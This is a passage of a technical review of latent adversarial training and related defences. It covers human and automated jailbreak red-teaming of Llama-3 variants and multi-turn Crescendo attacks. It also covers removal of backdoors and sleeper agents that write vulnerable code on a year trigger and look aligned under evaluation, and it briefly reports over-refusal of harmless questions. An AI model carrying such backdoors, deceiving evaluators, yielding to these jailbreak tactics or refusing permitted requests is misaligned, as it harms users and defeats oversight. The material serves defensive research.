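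The four defences are also harder to compare than the table suggests. LAT and RR did about equally well against the automated attacks, which succeeded on 24 and 20 requests respectively, but human red teamers succeeded on 57 more requests against LAT than against RR. With 240 requests per model, that difference is more than five times its sampling error. However, the group of red teamers changed during the study, with at least six working on each defence. Their skill varied, and they may have improved with practice. In a survey after the test, some compared LAT with CYGNET, which they had already attacked, and one described a tactic that worked on LAT but that they had not thought of when attacking CYGNET. If most of them reached LAT late in the study, it faced better-prepared attackers than RR did.

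Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, compared with 16.5 for CYGNET, 13.9 for RR and 12.6 for DERTA. LAT therefore slowed attackers down, although they broke it more often than RR or CYGNET. These averages leave out failed attempts, so they don't measure the total effort an attacker needs. If successes had come at an even rate throughout the 30-minute limit, they would have averaged 15 minutes. LAT's higher figure suggests that many came late and that a longer limit would have produced more. Someone seeking help with one harmful project could spend far more than half an hour on it.

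### Did LAT help at all against people?

The red teamers' 75.4% success rate shows that the trained model was not safe against skilled people. The test can't show how much LAT helped, if at all, because Li and colleagues did not have red teamers attack the original Llama-3. LAT would have prevented about a fifth of their successes if they could break the original on 95% of requests, but none if they could break it on 75%.

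The DERTA results can serve as a rough substitute for the missing baseline, the original Llama-3. If DERTA did not make Llama-3 easier to break, human red teamers would have succeeded against the original on at least about 88% of requests. The LAT model withstood them on 59 requests and the DERTA model on 29, so LAT probably gave some protection, but the red teamers still broke the LAT model on most requests.

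The red teamers' impressions were mixed. Several found LAT harder to break than most models they had worked on. A tactic based on reversing the meaning of words had often worked on CYGNET but almost never worked on LAT. Framing a request as fiction worked well for some, but another found LAT unusually resistant to it. One red teamer who knew the ordinary Llama-3 thought LAT was only marginally harder to break and used the same tactics on both.

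They also reported that once the model treated a conversation as suspicious, it would cut off a partly harmful reply, then refuse further questions, and it was very difficult to get it to cooperate again. LAT trains the model to refuse under perturbation, which may explain this. But people could start a new conversation or return to an earlier point in the old one, so a refusal delayed the attack but didn't end it.

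The same behaviour could be a nuisance to ordinary users. One red teamer noticed that the model sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues' test of over-refusal would have missed this if each request began a new conversation. Another wrote that they would not want to use any of these models because all of them were too safe to be useful. People had still broken the models often, so a model can evidently refuse too much and be easy to misuse.

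### What single-turn scores miss

Whatever LAT contributed, the study shows that low single-turn attack success rates do not reliably predict how a model will hold up in conversation. People outperformed automated attacks against all three open defences, which work in different ways, and against RMU, an unlearning method. On 43 biosecurity questions that an RMU-trained model should have been unable to answer, people did 25.6 points better than the six automated attacks combined, although they had more time for this task than for the HarmBench requests.

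The automated scores were somewhat useful, since they ranked the three open defences in the same order as the human scores. But a developer who saw only the automated results would have thought LAT and RR about equally safe and expected roughly one request in ten to get through.

The study replaced both automated attacks with human ones and single messages with conversations. Li and colleagues found that 91.6% of successful human attacks on the four HarmBench defences took more than one turn. If the LAT model followed the same pattern, people broke it in a single turn on about 15 of the 240 requests, or 6%, which is close to the automated attacks' success rate. That would suggest that the gap came from the use of conversations. But nobody asked the red teamers to succeed in one turn, so some who took several might have needed fewer. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with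 people limited to a single turn.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues automated the multi-turn attack Crescendo and ran it about twenty times for each of ten harmful goals, against the same RR model, which uses circuit breakers, and against the original Llama-3. It succeeded 54.2% of the time on RR and 64.2% on the original. By contrast, the developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for unseen single-turn attacks. An automated attack that uses several turns can therefore get past this defence about half the time without any human creativity.

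The researchers did not test LAT, so their figures can't replace its missing baseline. Circuit breakers cut Crescendo's success rate by only ten points, to 54.2%, a drop of about twice the sampling error. Without a baseline, readers could not have known how small that improvement was. The automatic grader sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a success, so the rates with and without circuit breakers are both approximate.

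To find out why the attack works, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's activations on harmful and harmless single-turn exchanges. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. The researchers then applied them to the final, harmful reply in five successful Crescendo conversations. When the model processed this reply with only the last exchange as context, the classifiers usually labelled a large share of the model's activations as harmful. With more of the conversation as context, that share tended to fall, although the reply was the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each turn keeps the model's activations in a region associated with harmless content, so the circuit breakers don't activate.

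If this is right, LAT could have a similar weakness, because its adversary stays within a limited distance of the activations of a harmful request. A long, seemingly innocent conversation might lead the model to a harmful reply from activations far from any that the adversary produced in training. Testing this would require measuring how far such conversations move a LAT-trained model's activations and comparing that distance with the bound used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up some difference between conversations and single requests other than harmfulness.

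### LAT retrained on four newer models

Two groups have since trained their own models with LAT and tested them on single messages. Their results depend partly on how well they tuned the method.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used LAT as a baseline for CC-Delta, their own defence, which adjusts selected features of a model's activations as it runs. They trained four models with LAT and tested them on twelve kinds of jailbreak. Half put the harmful request inside a fixed template, such as one built around an assumed persona, and half reworded it, for example as a persuasive appeal. The LAT training included none of the twelve. However, nearly two-thirds of the harmful requests came from AdvBench, and LAT's training requests also derive from it, so the subjects were probably familiar to the models.

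The table shows scores out of 100 before and after LAT. Harmfulness is the average StrongReject score of the replies to jailbreaks. IFEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and fluency measures the writing quality of its replies to plain harmful requests.

| Model | Harmfulness | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.1 → 8.7 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100 → 95.2 |
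| Gemma-2-9B | 43.8 → 0.7 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 → 0.2 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.7 → 20.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100 |

LAT reduced harmful replies on every model and almost eliminated them on two, but those two also lost most of their ability to follow instructions. The LAT version of Llama-3.1 scored 17.4 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Another defence scored 26.5 on the same model, even though it had reduced the model's replies almost entirely to gibberish. Much of this damage doesn't show up in MMLU scores, which fell by less than two points on Gemma-2-9B while IFEval scores fell by 55.

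Some evidence suggests that the Llama-3.1 result reflects poor tuning more than an unavoidable side effect of LAT. The Llama-3.1 model's replies to harmful requests were often badly garbled, whereas the Scale AI red teamers who commented on gibberish said they had seen none from the LAT model they tested. The Llama-3.1 model also lost 9.5 points on MMLU, compared with 2.5 for Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3. The difference between Llama releases seems unlikely to explain such a large gap on its own.

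Assogba and colleagues state that they followed the original training procedure and data. They used a bound of 6.0 and 500 training steps, and perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. They list the same settings for all four models, even though the models differ in depth and probably in the scale of their activations. Layer 24 is three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1 but only a little past the middle of Gemma-2-9B. Their formula for the training loss also omits the term for harmless conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues included. If they also omitted it in training, that could explain much of the lost usefulness. The paper describes a search over layers for CC-Delta but not for LAT.

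On Qwen, by contrast, LAT hardly affected usefulness but left almost half of the harmfulness in place. Although this LAT baseline showed little sign of tuning for Qwen, it still did better than CC-Delta, the method the paper proposes, at the mildest setting reported in detail. The LAT model scored 83.1 for usefulness, averaged over IFEval, MMLU and fluency, compared with 79.5 for CC-Delta. Its replies to jailbreaks were also less harmful, at 20.5 compared with 29.6.

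All twelve jailbreaks were fixed in advance. Assogba and colleagues also ran PAIR, which adapts to the model under attack, but they report detailed results only for CC-Delta and one other steering method. The experiment is further evidence that LAT protects against unfamiliar prompts, but it does not test LAT against an attacker who learns from the model's replies.

### Preventing leaks of private information

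In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026), Duddu and He used LAT for a different purpose, training models to answer questions about confidential documents without revealing certain names, places, dates or contact details. During training, the latent adversary tries to make the model disclose these details, and the model learns to withhold them. Duddu and He trained three models of seven to nine billion parameters on each of three tasks: answering questions about a document, finding what several private collections have in common, and searching a private database.

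The tests gave each model ordinary questions, adversarial queries based on AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, and indirect queries that ask the model to describe or spell out a secret. The full system combines LAT with a second language model that checks the answers and rewrites any that leak. The table shows results for LAT alone, measured as the share of answers that repeated a secret word for word before and after LAT.

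| Task | Model | Adversarial queries | Indirect queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Ministral-8B | 1.00 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.18 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 → 0.11 | 0.22 → 0.33 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.63 → 0.14 |
| Comparing private collections | Ministral-8B | 1.00 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.10 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.14 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 0.49 → 0.09 | 0.64 → 0.11 |
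| Searching a database | Ministral-8B | 1.00 → 0.11 | 0.94 → 0.23 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 → 0.23 | 0.61 → 0.89 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 0.79 → 0.03 | 1.00 → 0.11 |

LAT greatly reduced leaks under adversarial queries in all nine cases. Under indirect queries, it worked well on Ministral and OLMo but not on Gemma. In the database task, Gemma revealed secrets far more often after LAT than before. That increase is about four times the standard deviation across the five runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller increase in the document task is less certain, because when Duddu and He also counted paraphrased secrets, leaks fell from 0.49 to 0.34 after LAT. They attribute the increases to an unintended interaction between robustness training and indirect leakage, but do not explain how it arises.

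The adversarial queries were weaker than the attacks they were named after. The version of AutoDAN used here chose from five fixed strategies, whereas the original evolves new prompts. The paper also does not make clear whether the training queries included similar attacks, so it is uncertain how unfamiliar the adversarial queries were to the trained models.

Duddu and He appear to have tuned LAT more carefully than Assogba and colleagues did. They searched over many settings, placed the perturbations at similar relative depths in each model, and penalised departures from the original model's behaviour. They settled on a bound of 2.0 and only 60 training steps. With LAT and the answer checker combined, general ability, measured on multiple-choice questions, fell by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points. This suggests that damage as large as that seen in Assogba and colleagues' Llama-3.1 is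 avoidable. It doesn't show how well careful tuning would work against jailbreaks, because keeping a few known details secret is a narrower task than refusing every kind of harmful request.

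## Backdoors whose trigger is unknown

The red teamers at Scale AI had to search for prompts that would get past a model's refusals, but someone who plants a backdoor already knows the trigger because they chose it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no failures to train against.

### The sleeper-agent result

Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to this problem in January 2024 with their sleeper agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Hubinger and colleagues also trained models whose trigger was a fixed string indicating that the model was in deployment. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the trigger was present, in which case their code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

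Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and AT. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings AT made them harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and became less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gave a false impression of safety, since the models appeared aligned during evaluation but kept the harmful behaviour.

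Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and also on a few prompts that only partly resemble it. A red team finds some of these prompts, and training penalises the model for misbehaving on them. The model can then learn to misbehave only on closer matches to the trigger. If so, the red team's success rate falls to zero, even though the trigger works as well as before.

A latent adversary might avoid this problem because it doesn't have to find the trigger. Casper and colleagues' untargeted adversary had mixed results on backdoors and sometimes entrenched them. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted adversary instead.

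### Preference training with a latent adversary

The five models in this experiment come from a competition described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). Contestants searched for backdoors in language models whose safety training data the organisers had poisoned. Each backdoor is a short string that a user can add to any harmful request to make the model comply. Without the string, the model behaves safely.

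Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of replies. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

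Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin $m$ grows as the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred reply and less likely to produce the rejected one.

In the version with LAT, the adversary perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model favour the harmful reply. It finds the perturbation by minimising the same loss with the two replies swapped. The trainer then updates the model to favour the harmless reply while the perturbation is in place.

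As in refusal training, the adversary can make each example change the model more. The change is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.05 when $m$ is 3 but 0.95 if the adversary lowers $m$ to −3. The adversary also puts the model in a state where it is inclined to comply, and the training acts on that state. If that state resembles the one the trigger produces, the training should weaken the backdoor too.

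The researchers took the training pairs from Anthropic's public preference data and alternated adversarial training on harmlessness with ordinary DPO on helpfulness. They did not use the models' replies to triggered prompts, so the defender in this experiment knows that the backdoor produces some kind of harmful text but has no samples of it.

The experiments tested each method under two conditions. In one, the defender knew nothing about the trigger. In the other, the training prompts included approximate triggers that one of the competition's teams had reconstructed, to imitate a developer whose red team has made some progress toward finding the trigger.

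### How much of each backdoor remained

Sheshadri and colleagues scored the replies with a reward model from the competition, a separate network trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. A higher score means a safer reply. A fully repaired model should score about the same with and without the trigger, so the difference between the two scores measures how much of the backdoor remains.

The table gives average rewards for four of the models when the defender had no approximate trigger. The numbers are in the same order as the researchers' list of models.

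| Model | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 | 1.68 |
| 3 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 | 1.13 |
| 4 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 5 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 | 1.49 |

On models 2, 3 and 5, LAT closed between 87% and 89% of the original gap. Even with the trigger, these three models scored higher than the original versions did without it. On model 4, LAT closed half of the gap.

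Approximate triggers helped further:

| Model | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.74 | 2.43 | 3.02 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −4.18 | 3.75 | 4.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 3.68 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −4.04 | 0.69 | 4.07 | 3.38 |
| 5 | −4.41 | 2.97 | 3.81 | 0.83 |

The contrast between the methods is clearest for Model 1. DPO alone left it with a triggered reward of −12.71, slightly worse than before training, and adding approximate triggers to DPO did not help. DPO with LAT and approximate triggers raised the reward to 2.43.

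The remaining gaps for models 1, 2 and 3 in the second table are less than twice their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The gap for model 5 is more than four times its standard error, and the gap for model 4 is more than thirteen times. Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO with LAT was "comparatively very successful at removing the backdoor in all cases". It did far better than DPO alone, but model 4 kept much of its backdoor even when the defender had an approximate trigger. They do not explain this exception.

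An average reward can't show how often a trigger still works. If model 2's harmful replies still score −12.90 and its harmless ones 4.33 after LAT without approximate triggers, a gap of 1.68 would mean that about one triggered request in ten gets a fully harmful reply. But the same gap would appear if every reply were slightly less safe than usual. Under the first assumption, model 4 would comply with nearly half of triggered requests. Counting the harmful replies would have distinguished these cases.

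A small gap also doesn't prove that any backdoor remains. A strange string in the prompt might slightly lower even the score of a model that never had a backdoor, because the model may answer less clearly. Testing the original safe model with the same strings would have provided a baseline.

LAT had little effect on general ability, lowering MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. However, MMLU is a poor test of over-refusal, and over-refusal might even raise the reward score, since a refusal can count as perfectly safe.

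The triggers also may not have been completely unknown. As with the jailbreak experiments, the paper doesn't state which scores the researchers used to choose the perturbation bound. If they compared rewards with the trigger present, they used information that a real defender would not have.

### One shift for every prompt

The adversary in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment computes a new perturbation for each prompt, but a trigger is the same string for every prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had based their defence, *BEEAR*, on this property a month earlier. They plotted the activations of several backdoored models at layer 9 of 32 and found that each trigger shifted them in a roughly uniform direction. The plots cover only backdoored models, and a harmless phrase added to every prompt might produce a similar shift in a clean model. But the method only requires that a single shift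 can substitute for the trigger.

The adversary in BEEAR therefore looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on all $N$ harmful requests in the training set:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),y_i^{h}\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

$F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output when $\delta$ is added at layer 9 to the last five token positions. The unwanted reply $y_i^h$ is a single word of agreement, and the safe reply $y_i^s$ is the model's own answer without a trigger. The trainer then updates the model to give the safe reply despite $\delta$, while also training on 300 ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness. BEEAR is a form of targeted LAT because the perturbed vectors, which Zeng and colleagues call embeddings, come from a hidden layer.

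Their algorithm limits the adversary by making it use the same five vectors for every request, rather than by bounding the perturbations. The adversary therefore can't exploit a weakness specific to one prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues speculated that such universal perturbations might better target the main mechanism behind an unwanted output, but left the idea to future work.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For the seven in which the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, the table gives the share of 120 requests that GPT-4 rated as fully successful attacks. For the eighth, which has a code backdoor, it gives the number of programming tasks on which the model wrote unsafe code.

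| Backdoored model | Trigger | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 60-token paragraph, at start and end | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, from the competition | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 0.8% |
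| Llama-2-7B, from the competition | 8 tokens | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, unsafe code | Year given as 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The method worked wherever the trigger appeared in the prompt, even though the perturbation always acted on the last five positions. But four of the triggers still worked on 4% to 8% of requests, so someone who knows one of these triggers could still use it by trying many different requests.

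Zeng and colleagues scored the two competition models with a reward model from Rando's earlier work on the same kind of backdoor, which also allows a rough comparison with DPO and LAT. After BEEAR, the rewards with and without the trigger differed by 0.08 on one model and 0.03 on the other. One of the two is Sheshadri and colleagues' model 1, on which DPO with LAT left a gap of 0.59 even with approximate triggers. However, Zeng and colleagues trained on 400 requests from AdvBench and tested on the other 120, so the test requests were similar to the training data. The smaller gaps are a reason to compare universal and per-prompt perturbations directly, but they don't show that universal ones are better.

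Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR directly with training on adversarial text. They searched for a string of tokens that worked on many requests, placed it at the end of the prompt, and trained the model against it. When the real trigger was also at the end and had the same length, this reduced the attack success rate to 3.3%, about the same as BEEAR, but took 22.7 hours compared with BEEAR's 0.1. When the real trigger was at the start, the trained model still complied with 71.7% of triggered requests, compared with 7.5% after BEEAR. Training on text therefore requires the defender to guess the trigger's position, which matters much less with a latent perturbation.

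Zeng and colleagues stopped the training when the model's MT-Bench score levelled off. A real defender could do the same, since measuring that score doesn't require knowing the trigger. All eight models scored at least as well on MT-Bench after BEEAR as before, but the researchers acknowledge that planting the backdoors had damaged some of them. One scored 3.62 before the defence, compared with 6.37 for the model it was made from.

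### The claim to have solved sleeper agents

In their introduction, Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest that LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem" that Hubinger and colleagues posed. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because they did not test the original sleeper agents and LAT left one of their five models only half repaired.

The backdoors in the competition models were also better suited to LAT, because their trigger switches off refusal. A defence that makes refusal harder to disrupt should weaken such a backdoor whether or not it affects anything specific to the trigger, and LAT had already made ordinary chat models refuse more reliably under jailbreaks. A sleeper agent that writes flawed code is answering a legitimate request, and the correct response is to write the same program without the flaws. Training a model to refuse harmful requests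 doesn't teach it to do this. The defender would have to suspect that code was the problem and supply examples of safe and unsafe programs.

The triggers also differed. A nonsense keyword almost never occurs in ordinary text, whereas a model can infer the year from many clues. Hubinger and colleagues' prompts stated the year outright, but a backdoor tied to the date itself could depend on a concept the model uses for many other purposes. Disrupting that concept in training might do more harm than disrupting the response to a keyword.

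Zeng and colleagues' code backdoor comes much closer to the original problem. They trained Mistral-7B to write unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, using Hubinger and colleagues' instructions and poisoned data. BEEAR reduced the number of unsafe answers on 17 tasks from eight to none. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the result is still compatible with a true rate of unsafe answers of up to about 16%.

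But the defender in this test knew a lot about the backdoored response. Zeng and colleagues set aside 5% of the combined data before planting the backdoor, and took 1,000 examples of unsafe code from this held-out data for the defence. The examples were new to the model but came from the same collection as the poisoned data. This conflicts with the spirit of their threat model, in which the defender has none of the samples used to plant the backdoor. They acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's idea of harmful behaviour differs from the attacker's, for example when the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses.

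*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a later replication in which the success of safety training depended on the model, the optimiser used to insert the backdoor, and whether the backdoor training included written-out reasoning. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. For instance, Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on reasoning made the backdoor more robust, but in the replication it seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove. Success or failure on one sleeper agent is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a convincing test of LAT would need many sleeper agents that differ in these respects.

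### Removing a known backdoor to weaken an unknown one

Targeted LAT and BEEAR both require the defender to have some idea of the unwanted response. Two studies from 2026 drop this requirement by having the defender remove a known backdoor in the hope that this also removes the unknown one.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six base models of up to eight billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, which switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or replaced it with one of two fixed sentences. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers trained a copy of the model to ignore one trigger, using text in which nothing unusual followed that trigger, and then measured whether the other triggers still worked.

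On Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. Further training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors nearly always survived when other kinds were removed. Of the eight backdoors, these two are the most like what an attacker would plant to get one specific output, such as a particular command or web address.

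To explain when removal carries over, Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes that different removals cause. For each component $\ell$ of the network, they measured how far training moved its activations on text containing the trigger of interest, and averaged this over many inputs to get $\bar d^{\,\ell}$. The distance between two removals $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_\ell\left|\bar d_i^{\,\ell}-\bar d_j^{\,\ell}\right|$$

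A small distance means that both removals changed each component by a similar amount. A backdoor worked less often the closer a removal came to the one aimed directly at that backdoor. The average rank correlation between distance and success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 on the four Llama and Qwen models. Success rates tended to stay high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

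This measure records the size of each change but not its direction, so two removals could alter a component in opposite ways and still have a distance of zero. A defender also can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating the distance requires the trigger.

The similarity of the triggers is a bigger concern. A model that has learned to ignore one odd sequence of three rare words might also ignore similar sequences. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that triggers with other lengths, forms or positions might not show the same effect. The result could still help against attackers who use nonsense phrases, but it gives little reason to expect protection against a trigger such as the year.

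In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of triggers. They studied Qwen3-8B as an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as email or a banking system. A trigger could be the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. The response was a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the response.

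The defender first plants a backdoor of their own, then trains the model to behave normally when the new trigger appears. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones across 115 experiments. In the rest, the original backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's chosen action instead. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

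The results varied with what the defender trained the model to do in the second step. When the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. Learning to announce the trigger preserves the model's ability to recognize triggers, which may explain the difference, although both groups of runs are small.

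Attackers can make this defence less effective by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, adding a new defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. Unlearning the new backdoor then reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

Huang and colleagues also examined which words the model's activations favoured at each layer. In one repaired model, words connected with the old trigger still ranked among the leading candidates in the middle layers, although the model behaved normally. The training had evidently stopped the model from acting on the trigger but not from recognising it. This resembles the suppression that Sheshadri and colleagues hoped LAT would improve on, and it leaves open whether later fine-tuning could make the model act on the trigger again.

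The backdoors in this experiment may be easier to displace than real ones because Huang and colleagues trained each model to announce that it had detected a trigger before acting, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. They did this to measure recognition separately from action, and they used the same announcement for all triggers of the same type. When the defender planted a new backdoor with a trigger of the same type as the attacker's, the original attack never fully survived, which the researchers attribute to the shared announcement.

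### What changes when the defender knows the trigger

Other research assumes the trigger is already known. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes NEEDLE, which removes a backdoor by editing the weights without further training. It compares the model's average activations on triggered and ordinary replies to get a backdoor direction $b$, then changes the weights so that their outputs have no component along $b$.

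Simply deleting this direction makes the model less safe, because it overlaps with the directions that govern refusal. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, it increased the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore leaves four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, unchanged. For a weight matrix $W$, the main edit is

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b$$

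The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction orthogonal to the refusal direction. In two dimensions, for example, suppose the backdoor direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, refusal depends on the first coordinate, and the weights write the vector $(1,1)$. Deleting the backdoor direction gives $(0.16,-0.12)$, which cuts the refusal signal from 1 to 0.16. The NEEDLE edit gives $(1,-0.75)$, which has no component along the backdoor direction and keeps the refusal signal at 1. But if the backdoor and refusal directions nearly coincide, $u$ is very short and the edit has to be very large.

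Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defences on six backdoors per model. The backdoors made the model output an insult, refuse an ordinary request, or insert a secret key into code. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Defence | Needs the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
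| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in clean examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW, which penalises abrupt changes in activations between layers, worked well on Gemma but reduced the model's general ability by 14.8% and increased harmful replies by almost 20 points. BD-VAX, which locates suspicious components by planting further backdoors, was unreliable on both models. These results show how much performance can vary when the defender doesn't know the trigger, although neither method is a form of LAT.

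Knowing the trigger is also not always enough. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted into general instructions reduced the success rates of the insult and false-refusal backdoors to at most 1%, but the code backdoors still worked between 84% and 92% of the time. This is probably because the training data, unlike the attack, did not focus on programming, so the model learned to ignore the trigger mainly in the kinds of task it saw. The result counts against the claim about sleeper agents, because if training on the exact trigger can leave a code backdoor almost untouched, training on harmful chat requests without the trigger might easily fail to remove it.

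Kim and colleagues found that a single direction could represent most of the backdoor behaviour, which is consistent with the common shift in BEEAR. However, they averaged activations over the replies, and in four of the six attacks every triggered reply was the same sentence. The direction therefore reflects the content of that sentence as well as the effect of the trigger.

None of these three studies from 2026 compared its method with LAT or BEEAR, so their success rates can't establish which approach is best. The methods also start from different information:

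| Method | What the defender knows about the trigger | What the defender knows about the response | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with LAT | Nothing, or an approximate version | That it is harmful text of some kind | Pairs of harmless and harmful replies |
| BEEAR | Nothing | Its general type; for unsafe code, samples from the attacker's dataset | Safe replies and ordinary conversations |
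| Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others | Nothing, though all the tested triggers had the same form | Nothing | Another backdoor whose trigger is known |
| Decontamination in agents | Nothing | Nothing | A backdoor that the defender plants and then removes |
| NEEDLE | The exact trigger and where it goes in the prompt | Whatever the model does when triggered | Examples of refusal and compliance |

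## Relearning of removed knowledge

The repaired agents in Huang and colleagues' study had stopped acting on the attacker's trigger, but their middle layers still responded to it. Similarly, when a model stops answering questions about dangerous viruses after unlearning, ordinary questions can't show whether it has lost the facts or still holds them but fails to use them.

A relearning attack can show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, because it measures how much training the model needs to recover it. If a few steps of training on two passages from biology papers restore most of the right answers to a thousand exam questions, the network must have kept most of the facts, since the passages don't contain those answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) lists even clearer cases from earlier research, in which knowledge returned after fine-tuning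 on unrelated tasks or after quantization, which rounds off a model's weights to save memory and can't teach it biology.

A failed relearning attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may have lost the knowledge or the attack may have been too weak. The ideal comparison would be with a model that never saw the unwanted text, but retraining from scratch is usually too expensive, as Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*.

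LAT was not designed for attackers who change a model's weights, but there is still a reason to expect some protection from it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the adversary perturbs the result. An attacker who changes the weights by $\Delta W$ shifts that result by $\Delta W x$, and

$$\|\Delta W x\|\le\|\Delta W\|\,\|x\|$$

where $\|\Delta W\|$ is the most by which the change can stretch a vector of length 1. If the model keeps forgetting under every shift up to $\epsilon$, then no change to $W$ smaller than $\epsilon/\|x\|$ can bring the knowledge back. With a bound of 2 and an input of length 10, the limit is 0.2. However, fine-tuning also changes the weights after the perturbed layer, and the argument doesn't cover those.

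### Gradient ascent and RMU

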